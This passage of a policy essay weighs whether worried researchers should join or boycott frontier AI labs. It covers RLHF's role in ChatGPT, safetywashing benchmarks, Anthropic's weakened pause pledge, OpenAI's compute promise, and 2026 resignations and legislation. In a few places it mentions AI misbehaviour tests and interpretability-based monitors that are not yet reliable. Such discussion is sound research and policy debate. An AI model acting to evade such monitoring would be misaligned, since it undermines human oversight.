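Carlsmith does not defend the race. Some people oppose slowing down even though they admit that, in some realistic cases, humanity survives only if it slows down a lot. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks it would be reasonable to ban a company from proceeding unless a neutral third party certified that it had met clear safety standards. The company's evidence would have to be at least as detailed as what regulators now ask for in nuclear power or commercial flight.

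This is close to what the Compendium wants, but Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint should admit its downsides. An international regime strict enough to work might concentrate control over AI in very few hands. A badly designed one might give authoritarian governments an advantage or cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He accepts that these downsides could sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint, even when misaligned AI still poses a significant risk.

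He also rejects the idea that safety researchers should largely give up technical work to campaign for restraint, because a pause helps only if somebody uses the time to do that work. He says human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems that can do alignment research.

The Compendium answers that people would still have to check the results. Leahy and colleagues compare this to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One early reader objected that the review would probably be more like smart scientists checking somewhat smarter ones, who would have to show all their working and be tested in extreme situations. This comparison seems right for the first systems that can do this research. How long it stays right depends on how quickly the systems improve, and Leahy expects them to improve very quickly.

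Even if Carlsmith is right about technical research, it doesn't have to happen at a company in the race. He points out that a company could drop out and keep publishing safety research for everyone, probably with more of its resources going to safety. Its researchers would then lack the most advanced models. How much that matters depends on the project. Karnofsky himself thinks outside groups have their own advantages and can do just as much good.

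### One more hire

A simple model illustrates Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that one more hire barely changes a lab's reputation. Suppose a safety team of *n* people gives a lab *n*/(*n* + 5) of the maximum reputation it could get from safety work. A team of 100 then gives it about 95% of that maximum. The next hire adds less than 0.05 percentage points to this figure, but might add 1% to the team's research.

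Critics reply that many small contributions add up. Remmelt compares refusing to work at the labs to a protest, which is more effective if several people turn up. In the model, he is right that the usual method of counting only what each person adds at the margin understates their responsibility. The 100 researchers together supply the whole 95%, an average of almost one percentage point each, which is about twenty times what each adds at the margin.

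However, the same curve implies that a boycott has to be public to work well. If half of the team left without anyone noticing, the lab would lose half of its safety researchers but keep about 91% of the possible reputation. Even if 90 of them left, it would keep 67%. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. It probably damaged Anthropic's reputation more than dozens of quietly declined job offers could have.

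Karnofsky considers whether he should act as he would want everyone like him to act. He rejects the idea because his choice has little connection with what rival companies choose. This is a good answer about rivals but not about other safety researchers, who read the same forums and take much the same career advice. When he imagines all of them leaving, he counts the lost talent but not the effect on legislators of seeing the most worried experts walk out together. The Compendium's side would say that this effect is the main thing a walkout could achieve.

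Remmelt goes further and says he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. This reverses the replacement argument, because a worse replacement would make the lab look as dangerous as he thinks it is. The preference makes sense for Remmelt, who expects almost nothing from safety research at the labs, but it should alarm anyone who expects more.

### Hubinger's reasons for staying

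Hubinger shares much of the Compendium's alarm, but he has stayed at Anthropic. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while saying that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, and said this "is happening faster than we thought". He believes that Anthropic "is trying its best" but isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence.

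Together these claims make a reasonable case for staying. If today's models are fairly safe and the danger lies in their successors, there is still time for research to help, and the people doing it need access to the models as they change. An insider can also give a warning more weight. Axios reported that Coxon's post became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it.

The Compendium's side has two good replies to Hubinger. If self-improvement is arriving faster than he expected, there is less time left for research, and his employer, Anthropic, is partly responsible. His warning may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, since many people took it for a public relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to market AI through fear. Hubinger's position is strongest if his team's work would not happen elsewhere and if he would leave once the work stopped being useful.

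### Positions in between

Some people would take certain lab jobs and refuse others. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) republishes an interview with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He thinks it is very reasonable to do safety work at a lab if the applicant has looked into the lab and concluded that the work is real safety research that won't turn into capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. He also thinks people can consider working at Anthropic in particular, if they are ready to quit as soon as it asks them to do something harmful.

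Mowshowitz is scathing about people who help build more powerful models in order to gain experience or influence. He thinks hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, are directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities, and he advises, "Do not be one of those people." He considers himself a moderate because he knows reasonable people who would have nothing to do with any lab. Wiblin replied that advisers whose judgement 80,000 Hours normally trusts disagree completely on this question, and that some think it insane to turn down almost any role at a leading lab.

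Mowshowitz's rule deals with the replacement argument better than a blanket yes or no, because it depends on what the person would be doing. But it is hard to apply. The Compendium counts interpretability and scalable oversight as work that helps companies race or earn money, so by its standards few lab safety jobs would pass. The rule also leaves out reputation, since a team doing excellent research can still make a lab look safer than it is.

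Paul Christiano has chosen to help oversee a lab by joining OpenAI's board. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He may be able to do more on the board than an ordinary researcher could, but his reputation makes the legitimation problem worse because outsiders who wouldn't notice one more hire will notice him.

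After several people left OpenAI, Akash argued that lab staff should seriously consider quitting for policy work, because competitive pressure dominated inside the labs while governments were still unsure what to do. He wanted everyone on a lab governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking and writing about their alternatives. He also thought that people who hope to work at a lab one day avoid criticising the labs.

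In his comments on the Compendium, he said he could think of about ten junior or mid-career people who had left technical research in the previous year to help policymakers understand AI. He thought they were probably having far more impact than if they had stayed. This view fits the Compendium's aims, and one of its authors broadly agreed with him.

The usual objection is that if the most worried people leave, the labs will have almost nobody left who takes safety seriously. Akash granted that this would be a concern if very many people left, but he thought higher pay, less bureaucracy and more exciting work would keep plenty of them at the labs anyway. Another commenter largely agreed but pointed out that governments are slow to hire, and saw no dishonour in staying at a lab and doing moderately useful work until a government offer came with a start date.

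## What the record shows on the disputed points

### Safety research and capabilities

Leahy and colleagues expect safety research to help companies race, so techniques from safety teams should turn up in the labs' most successful products. Defenders of lab work can accept that this happens, but they think that the labs would soon have found the same techniques anyway, or that the safety gains were worth the extra speed.

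Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote a detailed history of the question, *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that turned language models into products at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

The main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI worked on it as a first step towards scalable oversight. It also made the product much better. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. Its staff could call this safety work because a model that looks things up might be more honest. A researcher who was there described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

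Much the same happened at other labs. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought that such an easy method wouldn't work, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant so that its researchers would have something to align.

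The techniques did spread, but it is much harder to say how much difference this made. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against him, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because engineers had trained the model to please raters. When a reader pressed him, Ngo conceded that correcting for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

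Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. She concludes that only OpenAI could have started the race. Ngo thinks this overstates the case because chips were getting cheaper for everyone. One of his critics puts the acceleration at two to four years at most, while harsher critics, who call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, guess at least a few years. These estimates are close, but they are all guesses.

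Christiano also defended faster progress on the grounds that if researchers hold back while chips accumulate, they create an overhang that lets somebody later scale up a powerful model very suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes a fixed amount of computation and that the world's stock of chips doubles every year. If AGI arrives in two years, the step to superintelligence takes six months. If AGI arrives today, with a quarter of the chips, it takes about 17 months. People gain 11 months with the systems they most need to study, but superintelligence still arrives 13 months sooner.

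The gain shrinks if early success makes companies buy chips faster. If the stock of chips quadruples every year after an early AGI, the step takes about 13 months instead of 17. Something like this happened after ChatGPT. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, now thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked.

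Marks accepted many of Ngo's other examples and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, but he doubted that the work made things worse overall. He argued that today's AIs could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they do much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. Ngo replied that most of the good news was luck. Marks agreed that the effects of luck need to be separated from those of useful research, but neither of them has a way to do it.

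In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much safety and capabilities overlap. They used the title word to mean passing off gains in general capability as progress on safety, which is narrower than improving a company's image. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests into one capability score, then checked how closely this tracked its scores on safety benchmarks. One of the team recalled in a comment on Ngo's post that about half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, including tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. A lab could therefore report better safety scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

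The study does not show that safety research causes capability gains, and the models in it are now old. Ngo sees the same overlap in newer work on grading tasks that nobody can easily check and on training AI systems to do alignment research. A system that gets better at alignment research will probably also get better at making AI more powerful.

Lab teams have also produced results that are hard to dismiss as disguised capabilities work. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

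Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and is turning to work that can produce useful results within 18 months. The company already runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

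Leahy and colleagues are right about the years that led to ChatGPT. That history is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a safety job today, because Ngo's account is about a few people who set research directions when the field was tiny. One more member of a large safety team has far less power to help or harm.

### Voluntary commitments

Leahy and colleagues complain that companies can amend their safety policies as they see fit. If so, companies will probably weaken those policies when keeping them looks expensive. Evan Hubinger expected more from responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which he called "pauses done right".

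In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company kept a version of this pledge for more than two years but loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each danger level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided its next security standard did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and put the standard into effect the same month.

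Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are good. For example, its staff found that assessments every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But the company decided for itself whether its reasons were good enough.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

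Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or sharply speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

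Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case Leahy fears and Karnofsky expects. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that does not commit it to pausing.

The change is not necessarily hypocritical. Someone who accepts the replacement argument thinks that pausing alone makes the world less safe, and so would consider the old pledge a mistake and Anthropic right to drop it. But this defence implies that the pledge would have failed when it mattered most. Anthropic withdrew it before having to keep it, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the others move ahead, had not yet arisen.

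Anthropic's policy had some effects. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

This partly supports Christiano, who thought voluntary policies would make regulation more likely. But the new rules mostly require companies to publish their plans, not to stop. Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047, a tougher California bill, because the state could have penalised companies before any harm occurred. It offered lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Anthropic then endorsed the lighter California law that passed in 2025. A lab with an RSP seems to help laws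 that resemble it and resist those that go further.

OpenAI's best-known promise fared worse. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The promise covered only compute secured by then, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If a company's stock of chips triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is less than 1% of its stock three years later.

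The team OpenAI set up to align superintelligence did not get the promised share of compute. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company. Its announcement had said that many teams would contribute, but to aligning superintelligence rather than to safety in general. OpenAI formally still has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

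The record clearly supports Leahy and colleagues on this question. Voluntary policies also seem useful even without trust, because Anthropic publishes each change, so outsiders can see exactly what it has given up.

### Evidence of reassurance

Broken promises matter more to the Compendium's argument if people relied on them, and at least one person did. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's LessWrong post about the rewrite, recalled asking Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was the real commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers now believe Anthropic has broken its commitments, so people can stop trusting such reassurances,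 though by then the company has benefited from them for years.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote in a comment on Ngo's post that, around 2018, the company coached researchers to deflect questions about extinction. They were told to call such talk alarmism from science fiction and to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because the company had a team of expert researchers building it.

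This is almost exactly what Leahy and colleagues describe. But it is one person's memory of one company, and it doesn't show that DeepMind's attempt to reassure people succeeded. Some evidence also suggests that labs need this help less than critics suppose. An early Anthropic investor who is himself worried about AI risk thinks that pointing to backers like him may have helped the company recruit at first, but that it could have raised as much money without them.

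An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give legislators or job applicants two descriptions of a lab that differ only in whether it has a strong safety team, then ask whether they would regulate the lab or work there. Comparing the answers would begin to measure the legitimation effect.

### Influence from inside

The DeepMind story also contains evidence for the other side. The same former employee says that months of intensive advocacy inside the company changed the script, and that safety researchers could then publish more. The resistance had come mainly from middle managers, not from the top. Insiders therefore won permission to talk about the danger, but the story does not show that they slowed anything down.

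Marks is sceptical of one common reason for joining a lab, which is to give worried employees political leverage over its leaders. He thinks this is a weak plan now, and expects employees to lose influence as AI does more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders respond well to good arguments, so evidence is more useful than pressure. He admits that they may have fooled him, in which case they would probably fool a newcomer too.

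Two departures in 2026 suggest that some insiders had given up on persuasion. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning about extinction, he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its partial pause in August fits that claim, but came only after the Hugging Face break-in.

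Resignations like these can't settle whether insiders have influence, because the public sees only some of the cases. An employee who talks managers out of a dangerous launch has no reason to resign and usually can't discuss it, while one who fails may stay for the salary or leave quietly. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company, and the company threatened the equity of those who refused to sign, so we can infer very little from former employees' silence in those years.

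Differences in fame also skew the evidence. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, pointed out to Ngo that Daniel Kokotajlo became a well-known critic of OpenAI partly because he had worked there. A more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. In early 2023, Kulveit's group noticed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write them up. It got almost no credit, and for some time it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If former insiders get most of the attention, working at a lab and then leaving may do more for the Compendium's cause than staying away. However, Ngo thinks most safety researchers at OpenAI became worse at resisting the company's pressures.

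### Pressure from outside

So far, Leahy looks right to expect that patient explanation will win over some powerful people, and Christiano looks right to have expected that a real pause would be politically difficult.

Outside critics have won some small concessions from the labs. After news reports about its exit agreements, OpenAI said it would release most former employees from the ban on criticizing the company. It also published a fuller safety report on GPT-4o after critics complained that it had not kept its promise to show the risk in each category. OpenAI gave up little in both cases, and neither concession slowed it down.

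By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that legislators will listen, but weaker evidence of how they would vote on a law that would cost their country money or take away an advantage over its rivals.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, which is close to what the Compendium demands. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

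The November elections made some strong AI law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and groups campaigning for AI safety did well while industry groups did poorly, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But the same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature. Candidates had also campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so people who voted for tougher AI rules did not necessarily want to stop AGI.

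Nor can outside campaigners claim all the credit, because public attention to extinction risk surged after Coxon resigned and Hubinger backed him.
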